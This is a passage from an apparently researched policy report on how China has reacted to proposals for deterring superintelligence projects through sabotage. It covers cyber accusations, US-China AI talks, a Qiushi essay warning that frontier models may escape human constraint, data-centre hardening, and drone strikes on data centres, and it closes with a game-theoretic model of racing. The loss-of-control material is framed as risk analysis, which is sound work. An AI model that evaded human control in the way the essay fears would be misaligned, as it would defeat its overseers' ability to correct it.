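China denies all of it. Lin said the August announcement lacked evidence and confused right and wrong, and that China opposes hacking and punishes it under its laws. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published several reports on Volt Typhoon. It called Volt Typhoon an American invention and said the evidence pointed to a criminal ransomware gang. Mao responded similarly on 4 November 2026, when a reporter asked about a British warning that China was highly likely to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. She accused Britain of pouring the "new wine" of holding back Chinese AI into the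 "old bottle" of cyberattacks, as reported in Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

Chinese officials may have been less categorical in private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, they made indirect remarks linking the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning, but the remarks were ambiguous, and the account comes from the American side.

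The American accusation is better documented than the Chinese one. Several allied governments endorsed the findings on Volt Typhoon, and private companies independently found traces of the group, whereas the time centre case depends on evidence from Chinese state bodies. But both governments ask outsiders to trust their intelligence agencies about the other side's intent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. If both accusations are true, the two governments do prepare sabotage in peacetime, and perhaps even let each other know it. But the alleged preparations are for a war, and they target water, power and timekeeping. Neither government has publicly accused the other of planning to sabotage an AI project because it was about to succeed.

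Lin's complaint also suggests how Beijing would react to a hidden tool in an AI laboratory's network. He called pre-positioning dangerous in itself, even before it caused any damage. The covert part of MAIM needs such preparation because a saboteur can rarely break into a well-guarded network at short notice. By Lin's reasoning, China would have a grievance as soon as the tool was in place, even if American officials thought of it as insurance.

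### Human control and the United Nations

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI for the UN weapons talks in Geneva, China said that humans should keep control of AI weapons, that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through AI, and that no country should use a lead in AI to undermine another's sovereignty. Officials have since warned against an arms race and often repeated the point about human control. Xi said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

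Requiring human control would do little to prevent sabotage. It only determines who makes a decision, so a general who personally ordered an attack on a rival's laboratory would comply with it. The principle about absolute advantage is more relevant because it condemns the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter. However, the Chinese paper relies on self-restraint and proposes no penalty for a country that ignores the principle.

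China's position, as Mao put it in November, is that every country faces cyber risks from AI and that the United Nations should write new international rules. The UN already has one rule that applies. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that a state should not use cyber operations to damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The General Assembly then called on all states to follow the group's advice.

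The rule is voluntary, and each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so China could designate its largest AI data centres. The larger gap is that the rule concerns damage and offers much less guidance on dormant tools in a network, which each government accuses the other of planting.

China has been more cautious in these negotiations than its slogans suggest. In Geneva it has said it would ban autonomous weapons, but its definition of the unacceptable ones would cover few real systems. Among other conditions, a weapon must be impossible to stop once it is running. In September 2024 about 60 governments endorsed a non-binding blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul, but China declined. It may have preferred to keep the subject at the UN, where it has more influence, or it may not have wanted the commitments.

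Officials also object to rival camps. In August 2026 the United States reportedly planned to tell the countries in its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to duplicate initiatives. Lin responded that every country may choose its own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), and urged governments to give up zero-sum thinking. China is also recruiting members through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai this year.

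Because Beijing objects to dividing countries into camps, it would probably reject any joint judgment by the United States and its allies about which AI projects are too dangerous to leave alone, however strong the evidence.

### The talks with Washington

The Chinese and US governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS calls this a clear red line. Sun adds that after Trump returned to office and the two countries' leaders met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would keep cooperating on AI. The collection's introduction notes that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments.

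The Beijing summit also produced the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presents as a new vision. Here, "strategic stability" describes the whole relationship, including trade, and is only loosely connected to the term's nuclear meaning. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the summit touched lightly on AI and cyber issues.

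The planned talks took place in New York on Sunday, September 20. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer mainly discussed trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described that discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

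During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the Chinese and US governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

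Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. CBS News reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term, but Xinhua's announcement still uses "artificial intelligence". Neither version shows that the governments have begun to discuss superintelligence in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's sense.

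On 10 November, Bessent described the agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, and he confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents. It is unclear from published accounts whether the November round took place as a separate meeting.

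Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. There Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, in a direction Sun had recommended in June. But he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. A covert cyberattack on a laboratory might not count as major, and even if it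 did, a person would probably order it, which would meet the requirement.

China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

No public account of any of these meetings mentions sabotage of AI projects or attacks on data centres. The closest subject was espionage, which Trump discussed at the end of his May visit, according to the headline of South China Morning Post's *Xi-Trump summit live* (2026). Officials may have raised sabotage in private, but trade and finance officials led the September talks, and a promise not to attack data centres would need the consent of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The work on military crisis communications would be a more natural place to discuss such a promise.

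A promise of this kind has a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January the two countries exchange lists of the sites it covers, and they have kept doing so through several military crises. An equivalent for AI would be harder, because China and the United States would have to tell each other where their most important data centres are, and those lists would help an attacker if the promise failed. Neither government has publicly proposed such an agreement.

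### *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's journal *Qiushi* published an essay online with an unusually stark warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance", Qing Yuan (青原) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. The name is probably a pseudonym, which *Qiushi* often uses for essays by its own staff.

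In English, an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The usual Chinese translation is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), but Qing Yuan writes *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). Some Chinese readers take this to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). It is still plausible that Qing Yuan means a runaway process, because the same passage also says that advanced AI agents already show signs of continually evolving by themselves and that existing tests cannot predict what they will be able to do.

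Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It is still not a statement by the leadership. Qing Yuan quotes Xi several times on opportunities, governance and keeping AI controllable, but the sentence about human survival is Qing Yuan's own. The editors evidently stood by it, because eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website ran the part of the essay that lists the dangers, including that sentence, as a separate article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), or "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"

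In the full essay, Qing Yuan argues that such risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone, so countries need common rules, with shared monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, would have a threatened state stop its rival. The shorter article leaves out most of the remedies, so someone who read only that version might think the Party was preparing to act against dangerous projects.

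The fear could support either conclusion. If a runaway American system might kill everyone in China, Chinese leaders would have reason to want it stopped whether or not Washington had accepted any rules. Qing Yuan does not consider what a country should do if another refuses to cooperate, or if the rules come too late. Delay is a real possibility, since Qing Yuan complains in the same essay that agreeing on a single international technical standard can take years.

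Two of Qing Yuan's principles weigh against sabotage. One is that governments should jointly oppose anyone who puts their own country's security above that of others in AI. That description fits a state that bombs another country's data centre to make itself safer. The other is that each sovereign state may choose its own way of governing AI. Both are mainly aimed at the United States, which the essay criticises, without naming it, for export controls and exclusive clubs. But they would also bind China if Beijing took them seriously.

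The essay therefore gives Beijing a reason to support joint rules, but it contains no argument for stopping a rival by force and no call for China or anyone else to slow down. A Chinese strategist arguing for sabotage could now cite the Party's own journal on the size of the danger, but would have to ignore most of the essay's recommendations.

Those recommendations are modest for a threat to human survival. Because a comprehensive agreement is out of reach for now, Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust in less sensitive areas first, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. In September, Beijing and Washington had already agreed to go further when they set up the channel for AI incidents.

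## Hardening, dispersal and secrecy in China

Beijing has not publicly answered the American proposals, so evidence of its reaction has to come from what China builds, regulates and forbids. A government that feared sabotage might harden its AI projects, using physical protection, cyber defence, spare capacity or dispersal to make them more difficult to damage. It might also hide them. China has done some of both, mostly for reasons unrelated to attack.

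*Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025 and the CNAS report in August 2026, so neither can have caused a policy that predates it. A later policy might be a response, but the case for that is weak if cheap electricity or American export controls would explain the policy just as well and no Chinese source mentions sabotage.

### Data centres in the west

China's programme for placing data centres is called "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算). Planners proposed it in 2020 and the government launched it in February 2022, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defence institute. It has eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia have cool air and plenty of renewable power, so they take work that can wait, such as training models. The hubs around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing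 handle work that needs a fast response.

The state broadcaster CCTV gave the same reason in October 2026, telling viewers that the places that need computing lack electricity, while the places with electricity lack computing. It praised the caves that house servers in Guizhou for their natural coolness and did not mention protection. A few days later, it reported that an undersea data centre off Shanghai had begun full commercial operation, drawing its power directly from a wind farm. Protection from naval attack was probably not a priority in choosing that site.

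China has moved industry inland before for fear of attack. From 1964, Mao Zedong's "Third Front" campaign built arms factories and heavy industry in provinces such as Guizhou, Sichuan and Gansu, out of easy reach of the Americans and later the Soviets. The official slogan called for sites to be close to mountains, dispersed and hidden. Today's planners have chosen some of the same provinces, but they publicize the sites on the evening news. Searches found no Chinese source that connects the new layout with the risk of attack, but they were too brief to rule one out.

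China is usually said to have had more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the Washington policy group SCSP, traces this figure to an analyst at a consultancy affiliated with China's industry ministry. The figure is less exact than it looks, because the report's summary says it covers centres built or announced, while the main text says it covers those finished or under construction. Strider's own search found 207 centres, of which 106 were operating. More than half were in ten regions, although every region except Tibet had at least one.

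Newer official figures measure capacity instead of counting buildings. The industry ministry put China's AI computing at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), according to 新华社's *我国智算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). The National Data Administration put the total at 2,450 a month later, according to 每经网's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). The 12% rise may reflect new construction, but the two agencies may also count differently. Both totals far exceed the old target of 105 exaflops by 2025. Part of that gap may arise because the new figures count lower-precision operations, which chips do faster, while Hanso gives the overall target in higher-precision operations.

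Western China still has a smaller share of the country's AI computing than the publicity suggests. In June the eastern provinces held 55.9% and the western ones 32.6%, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The National Data Administration also says that the eight hubs, together with three zones for coordinating computing with power supply, hold more than 85%. The figures are compatible because several of the hubs are in the east.

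Spreading computing across eight hubs protects the national total from any single strike, but it does much less to protect a large training run, which needs many chips close together. CCTV showed 26 computing centres being built at once in Horinger, a new district in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek plans a data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, in the same region, according to 钛媒体's *中国AI热潮，正把数据中心“搬”向草原* (2026), but the article is labelled as AI-generated, so the claim needs checking. A site of that size, identified as DeepSeek's, would be easier to find than the laboratory's present computers.

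China is also doing roughly what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise by building far from cities, but for the sake of the electricity bill.

Central management creates its own weakness. By July officials had connected about three-fifths of the country's AI computing to a national monitoring platform. That month Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said 70% of computing resources were in a database that shows each centre's condition in real time. The database lets managers send work to idle machines, but it would also give an intruder a current list of targets.

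### Rules on protecting computing sites

Some Chinese rules do address the risk of attack. The Civil Air Defence Law of 1996 requires protective measures and repair plans for "important economic targets", including research bases, communications hubs and power stations. The list is open-ended, so officials could add a large data centre without changing the law.

The State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure deal with hacking. They apply to networks whose failure could seriously endanger national security or the economy, and they explicitly mention threats from abroad. Operators must check the backgrounds of key staff, test their systems at least once a year and give preference to secure and trustworthy products. The government does not publish a list of designated networks, so outsiders can't tell which AI laboratories must comply. In 2023 six agencies added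 a target of having disaster backups for all important data in key industries by 2025.

These measures fully qualify as hardening, and fear of attack is one reason for them. But they predate MAIM and protect power grids and banks as much as AI. The accusation that American spies broke into the National Time Service Center gives officials a more recent reason to enforce them.

A few buildings are also physically hardened. In 2018 the internet company Tencent opened a data centre in tunnels under a Guizhou hillside and presented it as a backup site. The objection in AI Frontiers to putting AI data centres underground probably holds for the newest ones, but Tencent put ordinary servers underground seven years before anyone proposed MAIM.

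Chinese officers value computing power. Strider and SCSP quote an April 2025 editorial in *PLA Daily* which argues that robots and other machines able to act in the physical world will let armies "trade computing power for time". That argument supports having more computing power, but one short search found no article in *PLA Daily* about defending data centres. Officers may still have written on the subject there or in journals that outsiders seldom see.

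### Domestic chips

CCTV says that the cluster at Qingyang, in Gansu, relies mainly on Chinese chips and handles more than a quarter of the large-model computing done by independent developers in China. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI accelerators sold in China in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, as cited in the same AI-generated 钛媒体 article.

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and are enough to explain this. Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency in semiconductors began even earlier.

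Chinese officials have nonetheless given a second reason, which is the closest any of them has come to linking an AI measure with sabotage. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or "kill switches".

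A chip that someone in another country could switch off would allow sabotage without a missile or a break-in. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours building controls into chips to deal with smuggling. However, the regulator did not mention that paper, and the bill then before Congress is enough to explain the timing of its complaint. No one outside China has confirmed that the H20 contained such a switch. The complaint also suited the Chinese government, which already wanted companies to buy from Huawei.

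### Researchers and exports

In late February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as China believes happened to Huawei's Meng Wanzhou in Canada in 2018. In March *The Information*, an American technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to give up their passports. DeepSeek had become world-famous in January, which gave outsiders more reason to recruit or question its staff.

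The travel warning came out a few days before *Superintelligence Strategy*. Both reported reasons for it concern people and secrets. Secrecy of this kind would also make sabotage harder as a side effect, because insiders know where the weak points are.

Another restriction began on the American side when NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on AI, adopted a policy in 2026 that limited participation by some Chinese researchers. NeurIPS then apologised and relaxed the policy, but the China Association for Science and Technology still stopped paying for researchers to attend and stopped counting the conference's papers in important evaluations. The China Computer Federation, by contrast, welcomed the organisers' clarification. CISS, the Tsinghua centre, summarised a *Nature* article that presented the dispute as part of a longer decline in joint research since 2019. Chinese institutions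 had supplied more first authors than any other country's at the December 2025 meeting. A boycott reduces contact between researchers but doesn't prevent them from publishing the same work elsewhere.

The draft export controls are the broadest of these measures. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed to control 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer it to foreigners through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules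 and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The timing of the draft, which appeared six weeks after the CNAS report became news in China, is weak evidence of a connection. Beijing was reportedly already considering limits on model exports in July, and it had put some algorithms under export control in 2020, when Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. A fear of strikes also does little to explain the rules, because they govern what leaves the country and would not stop a foreign air force from locating a data centre.

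The clearest prediction that China would hide its computers comes from an American paper, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Written from the viewpoint of an imagined Chinese planner, it forecasts that China would gather its chips into enormous clusters, perhaps disguised inside aluminium smelters or near the Three Gorges Dam, where nobody would notice the extra electricity use. The planner wants partly to avoid a clash with the United States before the project is ready, and a threat of sabotage would strengthen that motive. Smelters use enough power to make the disguise workable. The paper offers no evidence that anyone in China has proposed it, although a successful disguise would leave very little evidence.

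### Open-weight models

Chinese laboratories continue to release models whose weights anyone can download. The best such models are Chinese, and Amazon pitched one of its own, released in December 2026, as an American alternative, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

The October draft leaves room for this to continue. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Foreigners can test a published model and learn fairly precisely what it can do, so the officials who wrote these provisions were unlikely to be aiming mainly to conceal China's progress.

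The laboratories have commercial reasons to publish model weights. Free models attract developers, and a company short of chips can let other people pay to run them. Publication doesn't require a laboratory to disclose where it trained a model or what it is training next. Open weights are therefore strong evidence against general secrecy, but much weaker evidence about an unreleased frontier model, the one project an American saboteur would care about.

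### The Iranian attacks

Chinese writers could discuss strikes on data centres only in theory until 2026. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February, and within a day there was a real case to discuss.

Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike, and Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the site. The drones started fires, and the firefighting caused further damage. Amazon acknowledged structural damage and power cuts in a statement quoted by The Intercept (2026), which called the attack the first deliberate one on private data centres in military history.

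Banks, businesses and consumers across the region lost services. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that Amazon "strongly" recommended that customers move their work to its data centres elsewhere. Cloud companies normally survive such attacks by moving work in this way. A bank with copies of its data in Europe can restart there, if the law lets it send the data abroad.

On 11 March Iran's opponents also struck a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards, according to CSIS. At the end of the month Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, and on 1 April a drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*.

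The July attacks were heavier. After fighting resumed, Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain. According to Xinhua, the Revolutionary Guards claimed on 24 July to have destroyed the remaining buildings, which they called a key point for American military communications. Satellite pictures showed severe damage, and repairs were expected to take months. By early August the two sides had struck at least five data centres between them.

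In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In December a senior Iranian official said Tehran had a new list of American economic targets in the region, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026).

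These were cloud centres serving many customers, and nobody has reported that any of them was training a frontier model. An attack on a training run would have a different effect, because engineers save copies of a model as they train it. A power cut might delay them by hours or days, but losing the chips would delay them far longer, especially in China.

### What Chinese commentators concluded

Most Chinese coverage focused on the American side's weakness. *伊朗屡次打击美资数据中心，后者竟是美军“七寸”？*, a China News Service article of 5 August, asked whether data centres were the US military's "seven inches", the spot where a blow is said to kill a snake. It answered largely by collecting foreign opinions, including RUSI's finding that Amazon's cloud hosts Maven, a Pentagon AI system, and an Associated Press judgement that data centres are conspicuous and fragile. Data centres have backup power and tight security,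 but even a reinforced building can't stop a missile.

Phoenix TV, relaying CNN the same day, stressed cost, reporting that a country with cheap drones can do real damage to a data centre, which is full of expensive equipment and hard to miss. The CNN story behind much of this coverage was Goldman (2026), *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*. Two weeks earlier 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service, had reached a similar conclusion in an analysis of the Gulf's building boom, noting that data centres are physical and cannot be hidden.

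A more pointed commentary, reposted from a personal account, appeared on the military channel of 中华网. The writer argued that once the US military had put its core abilities on commercial clouds, the data centres had become lawful military targets. The writer is unreliable about the attacks themselves, claiming without support that those in July cut the efficiency of American intelligence analysis by 90%, and dating the first strike on the Bahrain site to 30 April. The legal point is more serious, and it would apply to China too. Strider and SCSP found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres had documented ties to the Chinese military, its suppliers or organisations under American sanctions. A month later Guancha complained that Stokes was justifying attacks on Chinese civilian infrastructure. The commentary and Guancha could both be right about different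 buildings, but anyone who accepts the commentary's legal argument can't treat every commercial data centre in China as off limits.

In September 中华网 ran a commentary on Russia's strikes against Ukrainian data centres, which traced the practice back to Iran. It began by remarking that server racks now appeared in armies' battle reports and think tanks' papers. That may refer to the CNAS report, which had been in the Chinese news for eight days.

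The most useful item for policy is a digest of foreign commentary from Tsinghua's CISS. Its heading gives the date as 15–17 April 2025, but the year is a mistake, because the articles in it date from April 2026 and several discuss the Iran war. The digest's coverage of strikes on data centres therefore followed the Iranian attacks and came more than four months before the CNAS report. The wrong year would place it a month after the MAIM paper.

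CISS summarised a *Foreign Policy* article by Hamid Dahouei and Arash Reisinezhad, who work at American universities. They argued that a country with little computing power can still use cheap drones to deprive a rival of it, and that outside technical help can make such attacks precise. They also blamed Gulf laws requiring data to stay in the country for leaving data centres tightly concentrated, with no backup sites at a safe distance. They expected future competition to depend on which places on the ground can be kept safe and whether moving computers into space would remove the danger.

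The same digest included an American officer's proposal that the US military use commercial data centres in an emergency, with software rather than physical barriers separating secret work. If the Pentagon did this, Chinese planners would have a stronger case for treating any large American data centre as a military site. The digest shows that a centre whose scholars take part in policy debates considered the vulnerability of data centres worth covering, and that the argument for spreading them out was available in Chinese by the spring of 2026. It includes no comment on either article.

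Neither China News Service nor Phoenix TV applied the lesson to China, but Chinese readers would probably do so, because the buildings going up in Horinger are as conspicuous as those in Bahrain.

### Whether the threat caused any of this

China already had its programme for moving data centres west, its rules on critical infrastructure, its backup target and its drive for domestic chips before the MAIM paper appeared in March 2025. The reported warning about travel also came days before the paper. American threats of sabotage may have made officials keener on some of these policies, but didn't start them.

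The rush of construction in 2026 follows demand for AI and the supply of electricity. The export draft continues an older system of controls and coincides with a wider contest over technology. Of these later measures, only the Nvidia case involves a Chinese authority describing something like sabotage of AI computing, and the supposed means was a feature inside an imported chip. No Chinese source found so far cites MAIM or the CNAS report as a reason for hardening or hiding anything.

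It is too soon to expect much of a response to the CNAS report. A large data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, so any that Chinese engineers redesigned in September 2026 would still be under construction. Signs of a response would include air defences around the western hubs, building standards that mention blast, or decoy sites visible to satellites. The easiest response would be to stop publishing where the computing power is. In July 2026, more than a year after the MAIM paper, the industry ministry was still announcing regional shares of computing power at a press conference.

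## Whether the threat of sabotage would slow the race or speed it up

Most of what China has built and regulated predates the American proposals, so its record is not yet evidence of how Beijing would respond to a serious threat of sabotage. The debate has been mainly theoretical, and mainly among Western writers. Supporters of MAIM expect a government to hold back if it thinks rivals will sabotage its project before it can finish. Critics expect it to protect the project, hide it or speed it up.

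### An illustrative model

Suppose a government must choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. V is what it gains if it wins the race, L is what it loses if a rival sabotages its project, and S is the value of restraint, meaning what it gets by carrying on with ordinary AI. If x is the chance that sabotage stops the project, racing pays when

(1 − x)V − xL > S

The left-hand side is the average result of racing. Sabotage stops the project only if the rival detects the project (with probability p), the sabotage works (q) and the rival is willing to carry it out (c), so the probability that sabotage stops the project is x = p × q × c.

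If V = 10, L = 5 and S = 2, racing is worthwhile when x is below 8/15, or about 0.53. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for China or the United States.

| Case | p | q | c | x | Average result of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed project | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.3 | Hold back |
| Hardened project | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 4.6 | Race |
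| Rival fears retaliation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 4.6 | Race |
| Hidden project | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 5.1 | Race |

For the exposed project, all three chances are high, but their product is only 0.65, not far above the threshold. A government that wants to race can bring the product below the threshold by lowering just one of the chances. It can harden its data centres, hide them, or threaten to retaliate, as Hu Xijin wants China to do.

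The size of the prize, V, matters as much as the chance of sabotage. The threshold is (V − S)/(V + L), so if V rises from 10 to 15, even the exposed project becomes just worth attempting. At V = 100, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 93% likely to succeed. This is awkward for MAIM because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage one another on the grounds that superintelligence would be decisive, which also implies a large V. That belief would also make a rival more willing to act, but even with c at 1 the exposed project would face a 72% chance of sabotage, which is below the 93% threshold.

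A government that values winning the race (V) less than restraint (S) would hold back even if sabotage were impossible, so nobody would need to threaten it. China would be such a government if, as Chinese responses claim, it seeks no single breakthrough and expects its gains from spreading AI through the economy. That description fits Beijing's stated policy better than it fits DeepSeek or Alibaba.

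The loss from sabotage may also be smaller than it seems. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argued in an early response to MAIM that a state that halts its own project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is destroyed by a rival. If so, a government whose project is sabotaged still gets 2, the same as if it had held back, so it might as well try unless sabotage is certain. The threat would then deter it only if the saboteur could take away more than the project.

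Finally, the most direct way a threat of sabotage could speed up a race is by giving governments a reason to finish sooner. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance each month of finding and wrecking the project. A ten-month project would face a 65% chance of sabotage, about the same as the exposed project in the table. A seven-month project would face a 52% chance, just low enough to make racing worthwhile. A government that could save three months by skipping safety tests would have a reason to skip them.

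### What the model leaves out

The model uses a fixed value for restraint, S, but that value depends on what the rival does. If Beijing held back while Washington raced, restraint might be as bad as being sabotaged. S would then be −5, and racing would be the better choice unless sabotage was certain.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build their model around this dependence, describing the race as a "trust dilemma" in which each state would prefer to hold back if the other did, but would race if the other raced. In their example, the outcome is worth 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, the outcome is worth 2 to that state and nothing to the other. With these values, a state does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Verification could therefore be far from perfect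 and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

That result depends on a lone racer getting much less than it would from mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would, because racing risks war, loss of control and concentrated power at home. If a government thought the payoff for racing alone was 12 instead of 2, it would race whatever its rival did. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, governments mostly need good information about each other, and they would lose some of it if the threat of sabotage drove projects into hiding.

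*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model in which fear of disaster may not be enough to produce restraint. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is justified only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. With π = 0.1, D = 100 and I = 1, the prize has to be worth 910, and doubling the damage nearly doubles that figure. In the paper's version of an AGI race, waiting does not make catastrophe less likely, so D does not affect the decision, however large it is. Sabotage could add a penalty for racing, provided that the saboteur hits the state that races and spares the one that waits.

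False alarms would weaken the incentive to hold back. Suppose a government that holds back still faces a 30% chance that a nervous rival will sabotage it by mistake. The value of restraint then falls from 2 to −0.1, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the exposed project becomes worth attempting. The danger would grow if a rival mistook an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliated.

In the model, escalation matters only because it makes the rival hesitate. In practice, it could harm both countries, and others, far more than any AI project could benefit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. The model also doesn't distinguish gentle from violent sabotage, since both have the same q. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both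 sides, but that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hardening projects might therefore make sabotage rarer but each attempt more likely to start a war.

The model also assumes that whoever finishes first controls what they have built. A government that doubts this should value winning less. If leaders shared the worry in *Qiushi* about AI escaping human control, V would be lower, and less of a foreign threat would be needed to discourage them from racing.

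### Whether a rival could see the project

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that p would be high. Governments can count chips and data centres, but he thinks new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials even though they had watched China's computing power closely. He adds that a breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence agencies to report, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once.

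Spying also causes trouble, because the information a government needs to judge a rival's progress is the same information it would need to copy the work. A laboratory that found a foreign agent could not tell whether the agent was there to assess its progress or to copy its work.

Arnold describes how mistakes could lead to an attack. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The example is realistic because China is building a national computing network. Each side might also decide to attack first, reasoning that the other would attack if it suspected a breakthrough.

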